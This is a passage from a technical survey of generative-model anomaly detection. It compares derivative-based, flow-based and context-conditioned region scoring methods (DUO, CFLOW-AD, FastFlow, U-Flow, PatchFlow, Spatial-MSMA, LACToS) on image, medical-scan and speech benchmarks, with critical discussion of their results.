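4. It combines the results over noise levels and standardises both measures against normal images, which gives z_R for reconstruction and z_J for sensitivity.
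5. It returns S(x) = γz_R + (1 − γ)z_J, with high values indicating an abnormal image.

The method chooses its settings using 500 normal images. It rotates these images or turns them upside down, then uses the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered copies from the originals. It keeps the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least between normal images, relative to its mean.

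The altered copies also determine γ. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the amounts by which they raise the two standardised measures, and ρ the correlation between the measures on normal images. DUO looks for the γ that maximises

d = [γΔ_R + (1 − γ)Δ_J] / √(γ² + (1 − γ)² + 2γ(1 − γ)ρ)

For CIFAR-10, this gives γ = 0.206 and raises the predicted separation only slightly, from 2.63 standard deviations with sensitivity alone to 2.72. For CelebA, where the altered copies affect both measures about equally, γ is 0.507. A rotated photograph is only a substitute for a real abnormal image, so these weights may not suit the images the detector is later used on.

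### The benchmark of 12 pairs

The main test of Javid and colleagues uses each of four datasets as the normal set against the other three. The typicality results come from Glow models and the other columns from diffusion models:

| Training → abnormal images | Typicality | Diffusion likelihood | EigenScore | DUO, reconstruction only | DUO, sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.676 | 0.507 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
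| CelebA → CIFAR-100 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.773 | 0.753 | 0.888 | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.880 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.714 | 0.545 | 0.810 | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.469 | 0.599 | 0.873 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.538 | 0.480 | 0.642 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
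| CIFAR-100 → CelebA | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.427 | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 0.648 | 0.481 | 0.661 | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.635 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 0.961 | 0.660 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.994 | 0.636 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.701 | 0.584 | 0.838 | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

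Other diffusion baselines fall between typicality and EigenScore. DDPM-OOD, which reconstructs the image from several noise levels, averages 0.817. LMD, which hides parts of the image and fills them in, averages 0.771. DiffPath, which tracks how the score function changes from image to noise, averages 0.784, and its successor DiffPathV2 averages 0.810.

Sensitivity alone does much better than the diffusion likelihood, though neither number gives any information about location. This supports the view that derivatives measure something the likelihood does not, but the likelihood baseline is probably too weak. Its AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 is 0.635, whereas flows reach about 0.99 with plain likelihood. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it is 0.545, whereas Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 with another diffusion model. The benchmark also lacks a typicality test on diffusion models, which would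 show how much detection performance could be recovered by using the likelihood two-sidedly.

EigenScore's average also depends on its settings. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.869 after tuning the number of noise levels on validation data, and 0.834 with one fixed setting. Most of the gap between 0.869 and the table's 0.838 comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where they report 0.700 and the table has 0.427. Even 0.869 is below DUO's average. In their comparison with fixed settings, plain denoising error averaged 0.652, which contradicts their argument that this error should reliably be higher on abnormal images.

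CIFAR-100 is the hardest normal set for DUO, perhaps because its hundred classes leave fewer images outside the normal range. Against CelebA, DUO's AUROC is only 0.544, which is barely better than guessing, since random variation moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.02 with 500 test images of each kind. Reconstruction error alone scores 0.697 against CelebA but 0.122 against SVHN, and DUO has to use the same weight for both pairs. DiffPath reaches 0.887 against CelebA, but it uses a model trained on CelebA for every pair, so the abnormal images here match its training data.

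When Javid and colleagues used CelebA images to select the layer and noise levels, the result for this pair rose to 0.769. This version requires examples of the abnormal images, but the improvement suggests that the network contained the signal and that selection with rotated photographs gave DUO a less suitable layer.

On larger images, with human faces at 256×256 as the normal set, DUO scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope pictures, while EigenScore averaged 0.716 on the same two tests. With ImageNet at 64×64 as the normal set, DUO averaged 0.882 against SVHN and textures. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore on the same processor.

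### Why good whole-image results do not validate a map

The gradient norm can achieve a high AUROC even when the gradient map highlights the wrong places, because the norm doesn't depend on where the large entries are. The same is true of the average gradient that Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested.

Gradients can also give a good map but a poor whole-image score. If the gradient entries in the earlier tumour, which covers 625 of the slice's 65,536 pixels, were three times as large as those elsewhere, the tumour would stand out in the map. But the norm would rise by less than 4%, a rise that ordinary differences between patients could hide. If the entries were ten times as large, the norm would rise by 39%.

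The reversal on SVHN fits the earlier argument that a gradient map can make a smooth abnormal region look more normal than its surroundings. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) applies MSMA to patches, so it can flag unusually small gradients in a region as well as unusually large ones.

Some other scores discard spatial information that a map could use. Each eigenvector in EigenScore has an entry for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image of where the denoiser is uncertain. In one example portrait, the uncertainty was confined to parts of the face for a model trained on CelebA but spread out for one trained on CIFAR-100. Shoushtari and colleagues use only the eigenvalues and list the loss of the eigenvectors as a limitation. DUO's intermediate layers also have a grid of positions, 16×16 for the CIFAR-10 model, but its eigenvalues pool the responses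 from the whole grid. All 12 pairs in DUO's benchmark differ across the entire frame, so they could not show whether sensitivity rises at the site of a scratch or tumour.

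## Flows that give each image location its own density

DifferNet averages a pretrained network's features over the whole image before passing them to its flow, so it needs gradients to show where a defect is. Later detectors skip the averaging. They keep the features as a grid of vectors, and a flow assigns a density to each vector. Locations with low density are suspected defects.

This became the usual way to use flows in industrial inspection, but flows did not replace simpler detectors. *ReFP-AD* notes that most modern industrial methods score pretrained features directly, without an explicit generative model. Two such methods, PaDiM and PatchCore, remain strong baselines. PaDiM fits a separate Gaussian to the normal feature vectors at each location, and PatchCore stores normal feature vectors and measures how far a new vector is from the nearest stored one.

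### From features to a map: CFLOW-AD

*CFLOW-AD* (Gudovskiy, Ishizaka and Kozuka, 2021) trains one detector for each product category. Its main feature extractor is Wide-ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, with frozen weights. The detector takes features from three depths of this network so that it can respond to defects of different sizes. Early layers give a fine grid of vectors that describe small patches, and later layers give coarser grids of vectors that describe larger patches.

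A feature that is normal in one place may be abnormal in another. Each location i therefore has a position code c_i, a list of 128 sine and cosine values unique to its row and column. The flow's coupling layers use the same weights at every location but take c_i as an extra input, so the density p(z_i | c_i) of a feature vector z_i depends on its position. Each of the three grids has its own flow with eight coupling layers. Gudovskiy and colleagues train these flows by maximum likelihood on feature vectors drawn at random from normal images.

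The last step merges the grids. CFLOW-AD converts the log-densities to densities, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges each grid to the size of the image. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the resulting maps, the anomaly map is

S = max(P₁ + P₂ + P₃) − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃)

Each map's values lie between 0 and 1, so an extremely unusual location on one grid cannot outweigh the other two grids. But very low densities all end up close to zero, so unusual and extremely unusual patches get nearly the same value.

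CFLOW-AD can be seen as a more flexible version of PaDiM. If the normal features at a location were exactly Gaussian, a linear flow could reproduce PaDiM's score, the Mahalanobis distance. Sharing weights across locations also saves memory, because PaDiM stores a covariance matrix for every location. With Wide-ResNet-50 on MVTec AD, PaDiM takes up 3.8 gigabytes and CFLOW-AD takes up 0.95.

On MVTec AD, Gudovskiy and colleagues report an image-level AUROC of 0.983, a pixel-level AUROC of 0.986 and an AUPRO of 0.946. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each category's input resolution is the one that worked best on its test images. For transistors, the pixel-level AUROC was 0.805 at 512×512 and 0.980 at 128×128. With 256×256 inputs for every category, the average pixel-level AUROC was 0.979.

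The ablations suggest that the choice of features matters more than the size of the flow. Adding the third, finest grid raised the pixel-level AUROC by 1.4 percentage points, while doubling the number of coupling layers from four to eight added only 0.15 points. The position code added 0.5 points on average. It helped most on transistors, where the AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.805, and made almost no difference on carpet, which looks the same everywhere.

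### Keeping the grid together: FastFlow

CFLOW-AD processes each feature vector separately. *FastFlow* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) passes the whole grid of feature vectors through the flow at once. Each coupling layer splits the features by channel and computes its scales and shifts with convolutional networks, which use 3×3 and 1×1 filters in alternate steps. The output therefore has the same rows and columns as the input, and each latent vector depends on the features at neighbouring locations as well as its own.

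This mixing could in principle shift the signs of a defect to other locations. To check whether locations in the latent grid matched those in the feature map, Yu and colleagues added noise to one area of the latent grid for a picture of leather and inverted the flow. A new anomaly appeared in the same area of the feature map. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced the latent variables for the centre of an image.

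FastFlow has no positional encoding, and it tolerates misaligned parts. When Yu and colleagues randomly zoomed, rotated and shifted the MVTec AD test images, the image-level AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.992. They had also flipped and rotated the training images, which probably helped.

It is less clear how much the two-dimensional layout contributes, since the paper has no version with only 1×1 filters, which would remove the neighbours' influence. Increasing the mixing by using 3×3 filters in every step raised the image-level AUROC from 0.973 to 0.979 with ResNet-18 features but lowered it from 0.993 to 0.982 with Wide-ResNet-50.

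### A threshold without labels: U-Flow

A factory has to set a threshold to use a detector, and an AUROC does not provide one. *U-Flow* (Tailanian, Pardo and Musé, 2022) derives a threshold from the assumption that the flow maps normal images to independent standard Gaussian values.

The features come from two image transformers, applied to the picture at 448×448 and 224×224 pixels. One flow processes both feature grids. It starts with the coarse grid, sends half of the resulting channels to the output, and rearranges the other half into a finer grid that becomes part of the next stage's input. Training both stages together is meant to make the latent values independent across scales as well as within them.

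At each location, U-Flow adds up the squared latent values over the C channels:

u(i, j) = Σ_k z_ijk²

On a normal image, this sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with C degrees of freedom. U-Flow then looks for connected regions R in which u is at least λ everywhere. The probability that a given region of normal image reaches this level is

PFA(R) = (1 − F_C(λ))^|R|

F_C is the cumulative chi-squared distribution and |R| is the number of locations in the region. An image contains many possible regions, and some will look unusual by chance. U-Flow therefore multiplies this probability by N_T, the number of connected regions of any shape and size that fit in the grids:

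NFA(R) = N_T · PFA(R)

U-Flow computes a number of false alarms (NFA) for each candidate region, which is an upper estimate of how many such regions would occur by chance in a normal image. It flags the region if its NFA is below 1.

This rule is much stricter than it sounds because the number of connected shapes grows about fourfold with each added location, which makes N_T roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ for a 28×28 grid. Suppose there are 768 channels and the squared latent values in a region average 2 instead of the expected 1. Under the bound that U-Flow uses for the chi-squared tail, each location then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹, and the region must cover ten locations before U-Flow flags it. A defect that covers a single location would need an average of about 5.6.

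This strictness helps explain two results. Tailanian and colleagues found alarms in only six of 467 normal test images, and four of those six contained real defects missing from the dataset's labels. Lowering the limit from one false alarm per image to one per million images reduced the mean intersection over union with the true defects from 0.541 to just 0.540, because the required probability fell only from 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ to 10⁻⁴⁸³.

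The automatic threshold performed almost as well as the best threshold that could be chosen with the test labels, which gave 0.545. Tailanian and colleagues set thresholds for FastFlow and CFLOW-AD that allowed an average of one false detection per normal training image. These gave 0.383 and 0.318, while the best thresholds for the test images gave 0.493 and 0.430. U-Flow's threshold depends on normal images producing Gaussian latent values, and on brain scans it gave 0.147, compared with 0.228 for the best threshold.

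### PatchFlow and the earlier results

*PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) combines a flow with features that PatchCore made popular. It extracts features from an EfficientNet at three image scales and merges each feature vector with its neighbours. A fully connected layer, the "adaptor", then reduces every vector to 768 values to compensate for the difference between ImageNet photographs and factory images. A flow transforms the adapted vectors into latent vectors that follow a Gaussian distribution, and the detector computes the anomaly map from these latent vectors.

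The paper does not explain how the adaptor is trained. Likelihood alone would be a poor training objective, because an adaptor that mapped every feature vector to the same point would let the flow's likelihood grow without limit.

PatchFlow appeared in February 2026, but a workshop had accepted it in 2024, and it compares its results only with methods from 2020 and 2021. The table gives AUROCs and includes the older methods for historical context. All the figures for VisA, a dataset of 12 kinds of product including circuit boards, come from the PatchFlow paper.

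| Detector | Year | Features | MVTec AD, images | MVTec AD, pixels | VisA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DifferNet | 2020 | AlexNet | 0.949 | – | – |
| PaDiM (no flow) | 2020 | Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| PatchCore (no flow) | 2021 | Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.951 |
| CFLOW-AD | 2021 | Wide-ResNet-50 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| FastFlow | 2021 | CaiT transformer | 0.994 | 0.985 | – |
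| U-Flow | 2022 | Two CaiT transformers | 0.989 | 0.987 | – |
| PatchFlow | 2026 | EfficientNet-B5 | 0.993 | – | 0.965 |

PatchFlow's comparison on MVTec AD lists the pixel-level results of CFLOW-AD (0.986) and PaDiM (0.975) as image-level results. FastFlow's lead is also uncertain because, as Tailanian and colleagues point out, it uses different settings for each category. The remaining differences on MVTec AD are too small to rank the best methods, which VisA separates more clearly.

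PatchFlow works best with a very simple flow. Its image-level AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.993 with one flow step to 0.985 with five. Just and Ghosal found a similar effect on pixels, where fitting Fashion-MNIST more closely made MNIST harder to detect. Reducing the number of image scales from three to one lowered PatchFlow's AUROC to 0.978, a larger drop than any change in the number of steps caused.

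Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on 70 photographs of valve bodies. It classified all 34 normal ones correctly and found 33 of the 36 defects. However, the researchers had made these defects by placing nails on the parts, and nails are much easier to see than real casting flaws.

### Features in place of pixels

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 test images, while these detectors get nearly perfect scores on factory parts. But the detectors differ from that Glow model in three ways at once: they use pretrained features, score regions, and learn a narrow class of nearly identical images.

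Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on EfficientNet features instead of pixels, while keeping whole-image scores and broad classes. Across all six ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN, the average AUROC rose from 0.556 with pixels to 0.955 with features. With features, only CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed below 0.999.

A likely reason is that a coupling layer can no longer predict hidden values by copying adjacent pixels. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using features, because the feature flow also uses fully connected networks where the pixel flow uses convolutions. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that this change alone can improve detection.

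The gain is smaller for region scores. In *Flow Mismatching*, Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026) tested WT-Flow, a flow-matching detector, on MVTec AD with pixels and Wide-ResNet features as inputs, using networks of matched capacity. Features raised the image-level AUROC from 0.917 to 0.952 and the pixel-level AUROC from 0.904 to 0.975, but pixel-level average precision fell slightly, from 0.508 to 0.494. A coarse feature grid may find the right area but blur its boundary.

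Chen and colleagues' own detector works on pixels alone. It trains a flow-matching model, which learns a velocity v that carries noise to normal images. For a test image y and random noise x₀, it takes points x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + ty on the straight line between them and scores each pixel j by

t² ‖v(x_t, t)_j − (y − x₀)_j‖²

Here y − x₀ is the velocity that would lead to the test image. At a defective pixel, the model's velocity should point towards something more normal, so the two velocities should differ greatly. The detector takes the minimum over ten noise samples and averages over ten values of t.

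This method reached image-level AUROCs of 0.987 on MVTec AD and 0.980 on VisA, where PatchFlow scored 0.965. Pretrained features are therefore not essential for accurate inspection. But its anomaly score is a prediction error, not a density, so a pixel-level likelihood might not work as well. The method needs 100 passes through the network for each image.

When a detector uses pretrained features, their quality affects its performance. In *ADPretrain*, Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran CFLOW-AD on VisA with five feature extractors. Image-level AUROC ranged from 0.895 with CLIP-Base, which was trained to match images with captions, to 0.962 with DINOv2-Large, which was trained on images without labels. With the better features, this 2021 method almost matches PatchFlow.

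The flow can matter just as much. With the same DINOv2-Large features on VisA, Yao and colleagues measured 0.926 for PaDiM and only 0.851 for PatchCore, although they used default settings that may not suit PatchCore. With Wide-ResNet-50 features on MVTec AD, Yu and colleagues found much closer scores of 0.983 for CFLOW-AD, 0.991 for PatchCore and 0.993 for FastFlow.

Yao and colleagues also trained features on Real-IAD, a collection of about 150,000 industrial images, a third of them defective. Substituting these features improved CFLOW-AD's image-level result in 18 of 25 combinations of dataset and extractor, usually by less than two points. The approach requires labelled defects from other products, so it no longer learns only from normal images.

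### A score for each region

None of these papers compares a region score with a whole-image score while keeping the features and the flow the same. The closest comparison is between DifferNet, which scored 0.949, and CFLOW-AD, which scored 0.968 with ResNet-18, the smallest extractor in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Two other differences affect this 1.9-point gap. ResNet-18 is a stronger network than DifferNet's AlexNet, which probably widens the gap, but DifferNet averages its score over many rotated copies of each image, which narrows it. With a single copy, DifferNet scored 0.865, about ten points below CFLOW-AD.

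Region scores probably improve image-level detection of small defects, because averaging features over the image dilutes the signal from a scratch. The improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points. The benefit is clearer for localisation. CFLOW-AD and its successors have pixel-level AUROCs of about 0.98, while DifferNet's gradient maps have no published pixel-level score on MVTec AD.

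### Narrow classes

In MVTec AD, a detector for bottles learns only from bottles photographed in the same way. Yu and colleagues also tested FastFlow on CIFAR-10, with a separate model for each class, and got an average AUROC of 0.667, compared with 0.994 on MVTec AD. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 setup inconsistently. In one passage, one class is normal and the other nine are abnormal, and in another, nine are normal and one is abnormal.

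Pretrained features and region scores were not enough in either case. A PixelCNN scored 0.551 on the same test, so FastFlow's advantage over a model of raw pixels was modest. Photographs of ships vary in viewpoint, background and colour far more than photographs of one type of bottle. The abnormalities also change from defects to semantic anomalies, so the 33-point drop can't all be due to the broader class.

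Chen and colleagues list CFLOW-AD at 0.927 on MVTec AD, well below the original 0.983. Most of the other methods in their table use one model for all 15 categories. If CFLOW-AD was also trained that way, learning all the categories together lowers its score by about 0.056, while the features, region-level scoring and defects stay the same.

A broad normal class is less of a problem when the abnormal images look very different from it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a feature flow on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, and it separated them from CelebA portraits with an AUROC of 0.9999. A narrow class matters most for detecting small defects, which are easy to miss when normal images differ from each other by more than a defect would change them.

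## Scoring a region given its surroundings

CFLOW-AD gives its flow the position of each patch but no information about the rest of the image. Position is enough when an object, such as a bottle, is in the same place in every image. But in an abdominal CT scan, judging whether a dark patch is normal anatomy or a tumour requires seeing the organs around it, which vary in size and position between patients. Three methods from 2024 to 2026 therefore score a region using the rest of the input as context.

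### When a region needs context

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a runner, who is normal on a track but abnormal on a highway. They also prove that if a detector bases its decision on a representation φ(x) that is the same for an image of the runner in each setting, it must give both images the same label and so get one wrong. A crop that shows only the runner is such a representation, so no score computed from the crop alone can label both images correctly.

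Mishra and colleagues apply the argument to CLIP, whose representation of a whole image tends to mix the subject with its setting. The proof requires two identical representations, and real ones are usually only similar, so it doesn't show that every whole-image representation must fail. But in a test on 1,026 photographs, six detectors built on CLIP had AUROCs between 0.450 and 0.615. Their own system, which represents the subject, setting and whole scene separately, reached 0.802. All seven learned from both normal and abnormal combinations, which isn't possible for unknown defects.

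Other anomalies, such as the bright tumours on FLAIR brain scans, stand out with little context. On these scans, *MedIAnomaly* (2024) found that thresholding brightness gave the second-best Dice score, ahead of methods based on diffusion models. *MIRTO* (2026) standardised FLAIR brightness within each scan and compared it with three models that score the difference between a scan and its reconstruction. Brightness had a higher AUROC than the models when AUROC was averaged over patients, but not when the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of all patients were pooled, and its Dice score was never higher. This may be because the same standardised brightness does not mean the same thing in every patient.

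### The exact calculation and its cost

Let x_R be the content of a region and x_S its surroundings. The likelihood of the region in context is

log p(x_R | x_S) = log p(x) − log p(x_S)

In the earlier example of two pixels with correlation 0.9, the first pixel of the abnormal pair (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from its overall mean. But when the second pixel is −1, the first has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 1 is 4.4 standard deviations from that mean.

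A flow gives log p(x) directly, but p(x_S) is an integral over everything that could fill the region:

p(x_S) = ∫ p(x_R, x_S) dx_R

This integral has a simple formula for a Gaussian, but it is intractable for a deep model and a region of hundreds of pixels. Each region also requires a different integral. Even sampling a region given its surroundings is difficult with a trained flow, and *Projected Latent Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Cannella, Soltani and Tarokh, 2020) introduced a sampling method for this purpose. The three methods below each replace the exact conditional likelihood with something easier to compute.

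### Spatial-MSMA: patch gradients in context

MSMA measures the size of the score function at several noise levels for a whole image and learns which combinations are normal. In *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, Mahmood and colleagues apply this idea to patches of brain scans and call the result Spatial-MSMA. For the patch at position p, the method collects one norm per noise level:

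s_p = (‖s(x, σ₁)_p‖, …, ‖s(x, σ_L)_p‖)

Here s(x, σ)_p is the part of the score function that lies inside the patch. A normalizing flow then learns the density

p(s_p | p, h(x))

where h(x) is a list of features that a convolutional network extracts from the whole scan. The flow and this network train together by maximum likelihood on healthy scans, while a separate diffusion model supplies the score function. The anomaly score of the patch is the negative log-density. The paper illustrates the purpose of h(x) with a face: a brown right eye is normal by itself, but not if the left eye is black.

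However, h(x) describes the entire scan, including the patch, so the convolutional network could use a lesion's own appearance to predict its norms. This would make the lesion look less surprising. Training on healthy scans does not prevent this, because copying information from the patch also helps predict the norms of healthy tissue.

#### Results on simulated lesions

Mahmood and colleagues used 1,650 MRI scans of typically developing children, with T1- and T2-weighted images of each brain. They trained their model on 1,320 of these and added simulated lesions to 165 test scans, making the lesions 1.5 times as intense as the simulator's output. Simulation ensures that the lesions are the main difference between these scans and the training scans, but real lesions may look less distinct.

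The comparison included an autoencoder and two methods based on the same diffusion model. One fills in masked parts of the scan, and the other adds noise to the scan and restores it. GradCAM-MSMA uses gradients to trace the whole-image MSMA score back to individual voxels.

| Method | Share of lesions found | Share of flagged regions that touch a lesion | Mean surface distance |
|---|---|---|---|
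| Autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.19 | 3.63 |
| Filling in masked parts | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.71 |
| Adding noise and restoring | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.68 |
| GradCAM-MSMA | 0.43 | 0.16 | 3.75 |
| Spatial-MSMA | 0.83 | 0.96 | 2.10 |

GradCAM-MSMA had the worst result in every column. It uses the same kind of information as Spatial-MSMA, so scoring patches directly worked much better here than deriving a map from a whole-image score.

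The measures favour maps that mark too much tissue. A flagged region counts as correct if it overlaps a lesion at a single voxel, so one large region could count as correct while covering several lesions and much healthy tissue. The surface distance is measured only from the true lesions to the predicted ones, so false alarms elsewhere do not increase it. Mahmood and colleagues note that Spatial-MSMA tends to mark areas larger than the lesions.

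They also chose a separate threshold for each scan by comparing the map with the true lesions, which a hospital couldn't do. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) warns that choosing thresholds on test data can inflate results, and sets them on separate validation scans. Every method in the table had the same advantage, so the ranking is more reliable than the values.

The comparison doesn't show how much context contributes. It doesn't include a version of Spatial-MSMA without the position code or the features h(x), or a simple brightness threshold as a baseline, even though the researchers deliberately made the lesions brighter.

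### Isolating part of a continuous flow

Cao, Lu and colleagues use a different approximation in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A continuous flow moves noise x(0) to data x(1) with a velocity v(x, t), and p_t is the density at time t. The divergence in the earlier likelihood formula is the trace of J, the matrix of the velocity's derivatives. To score a region R, one can follow the density of the region's values while its surroundings move along their own path c(t):

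p_c(t)(x_R) = p_t(x_R, x_S = c(t))

This density also changes when the surroundings expand, contract or drift, even if nothing unusual happens in the region. Cao and colleagues call this "density leakage" and remove it by setting the velocities of the surroundings to zero, but only in the density calculation. The input still follows the path of the full flow, so the surroundings still affect how the region moves.

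Their theorem gives the rate of change of the density after this step:

d/dt log p_c(t)(x_R(t)) = −Tr J_RR(x(t), t)

J_RR contains only the derivatives of the region's velocities with respect to the region's own values. Integrating over time gives the region likelihood:

ℓ_R = log p₀(x_R(0)) − ∫₀¹ Tr J_RR(x(t), t) dt

A standard estimator multiplies the Jacobian by a few random vectors instead of computing it in full. For a region, the calculation is the same except that the random vectors are zero outside R. Fewer than ten vectors are usually enough.

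#### What the region likelihood measures

Cao and colleagues describe the density used for ℓ_R as a conditional density left unnormalised because dividing by the density of the surroundings is intractable. More simply, ℓ_R can be interpreted as the region's share of the log-likelihood of the whole input. The density of the noise and the trace both split into separate contributions for each coordinate, so if the input is divided into regions, their values of ℓ_R for one run of the flow add up to that log-likelihood.

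Conditional log-likelihoods do not add up in this way. In the two-pixel example, the pair (1, −1) has a log-density 10 below the peak. A flow that treats both pixels alike assigns each a drop of 5, but the exact conditional log-density of either pixel given the other is 9.5 below its own peak. The region likelihood responds less strongly to the broken correlation because it divides the drop between the two pixels.

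Since it is a share of the ordinary likelihood, there is little reason to expect it to avoid the likelihood paradox.

#### Mispronunciation in children's speech

The experiment tested this method on sound instead of images. CMU Kids contains 9.1 hours of speech from 78 American children aged 6 to 11, with phonetic labels for errors. A speech recogniser divides each recording into phonemes, the individual sounds of a word. Each phoneme is a region, and the rest of the recording provides context, such as the child's voice and the background noise.

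The flow is F5-TTS, a public text-to-speech model trained on about 100,000 hours of speech. For each phoneme, it receives the correct text and the recording with that phoneme masked, then maps the original recording back to noise. Without the mask, the model could copy the phoneme from the input recording without using the text.

Cao and colleagues also ran the flow without text. Their relative scores compare the two runs, which should cancel features of the voice that do not depend on which phoneme the child was meant to say. This is similar to dividing a likelihood by a background model. The table gives AUROCs:

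| Score for each phoneme | Text only | Relative to no text |
|---|---|---|
| Region likelihood | 0.641 | 0.668 |
| Density of the region's noise values | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| Length of the region's noise vector, compared with the expected length | 0.578 | 0.391 |
| Straight-line distance divided by path length | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Alignment of the path with a straight line | 0.516 | 0.738 |
| GOP-Codec, an earlier method using speech synthesis | 0.492 | 0.765 |
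| GOP-GMM, using speech recognition | – | 0.723 |
| GOP-CTC-SF, using speech recognition | – | 0.915 |

The two measures of straightness are based on the model's training, which uses straight paths between noise and data. A correct phoneme should therefore follow a nearly straight path, and an incorrect one should follow a more curved path. Straightness worked better than region likelihood, but only in the relative version, which compares the two runs. With the correct text alone, it was close to guessing.

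Both straightness measures performed worse than GOP-Codec and far worse than the best speech-recognition method. The flow did not learn from examples of mispronunciation, but the result of GOP-CTC-SF shows that the recordings contain much more evidence than the flow's scores captured.

The likelihood paradox also appeared at the level of a region. For the vowel in "cat", a mispronounced version had a higher likelihood than a correct one because of the flow's volume changes, and only a noise sample stood out clearly from the correct version. Path alignment ranked the correct pronunciation above the mispronunciation. The paper shows the paradox only for this example. Across the dataset, the region likelihood ranked correct pronunciations higher more often than not, so the score was weak but not reversed. Isolating a region can therefore remove the influence of the rest of the recording without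 removing the bias within the region.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the likelihood mostly reflects how the flow keeps neighbouring moments of sound consistent, so it is not very sensitive to which phoneme the child said. Image models rely on neighbouring pixels in a similar way. Cao and colleagues tested only speech, but they propose also using the method on medical images, where the rest of a scan would show what is normal for that patient.

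### LACToS: is this region typical here?

A likelihood can be too high as well as too low. LACToS, the method of Hong and colleagues, therefore applies the typicality test to regions. For a single pixel j, the ideal score would be

f(x, j) = | −log p(x_j | x_−j) − H(p(x_j | x_−j)) |

Here x_−j is the rest of the image and H is the entropy of the pixel's conditional distribution.

Scoring each pixel given its surroundings would work badly. The neighbours of a pixel inside a tumour are also abnormal and predict its value well, so the pixel looks normal in context. One pixel is also too small a sample for a typicality test, and sampling the possible values of each pixel separately in a 256×256 image would require 65,536 sets of samples.

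#### Superpixels and the independence assumption

LACToS instead scores superpixels, small groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. It assumes that, given everything outside superpixel k, the pixels inside it are independent draws from one distribution q_k. The score then becomes an average over the n pixels in the superpixel:

g(x, k) = | −(1/n) Σ_j log q_k(x_j) − H(q_k) |

Suppose that, given its surroundings, each pixel is dark with probability 0.9 and bright with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.325 nats. A superpixel with 10% bright pixels scores 0, an entirely dark one scores 0.22, and an entirely bright one scores 1.98. If dark and bright were equally likely, every mixture would score 0.

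The last case shows why using a distribution can help. If a region may be either dark or bright, averaging several reconstructions gives grey, and comparing the image with this average would flag both normal possibilities. LACToS accepts both, but it also accepts any mixture of dark and bright pixels, including combinations that never occur in normal images.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If a region is always entirely dark or entirely bright, one pixel determines the rest, so the assumption fails in some of the cases that motivate the method. Choosing superpixels with similar colours makes independence even less plausible.

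Hong and colleagues also analyse the score without this assumption. It can still work, but dependent pixels provide less evidence. If the n values of −log q_k(x_j) have the same variance and pairwise correlation r, their formula gives an effective sample size of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 pixels and r = 0.5, the superpixel provides only about as much evidence as two independent pixels, and normal superpixels are much more likely to get high scores by chance.

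#### The denoising shortcut

LACToS estimates q_k by adding noise to the whole image and drawing 5 to 20 denoised versions from the diffusion model. It uses the same versions for every superpixel, and collects the pixel values inside each superpixel into a histogram that serves as the estimate. An exact estimate would require removing each superpixel and sampling ways to fill the gap, which would take at least 2,600 samples for an image with 2,600 superpixels.

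The amount of noise involves a compromise. With too little, the anomaly remains visible and the denoised versions reproduce it. With too much, the surroundings disappear as well. Hong and colleagues bound the difference between the ideal score and the shortcut by

ασ + βσ^(−γ)

where σ is the noise level and α, β and γ are positive constants for each superpixel. The first term represents lost context and the second represents information that leaks from the superpixel itself. The proof assumes that these two errors have this form, so it explains the compromise more than it guarantees accuracy. The constants are also unknown, so the researchers chose the noise level by experiment.

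The leak can be useful when a normal region is usually dark but sometimes bright. A noisy copy still shows whether the region is dark or bright, so most denoised versions will match it, and LACToS is less likely to flag a normal region for being bright.

Colours alone are often not enough, so LACToS makes a second histogram from ResNet-101 features, which an autoencoder compresses to three values per pixel, and adds the two typicality scores together. On CT scans, using only brightness reduced average precision from 0.432 to 0.073. On X-ray images of baggage, the features made the results worse, and the final version leaves them out.

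### Varied normal images

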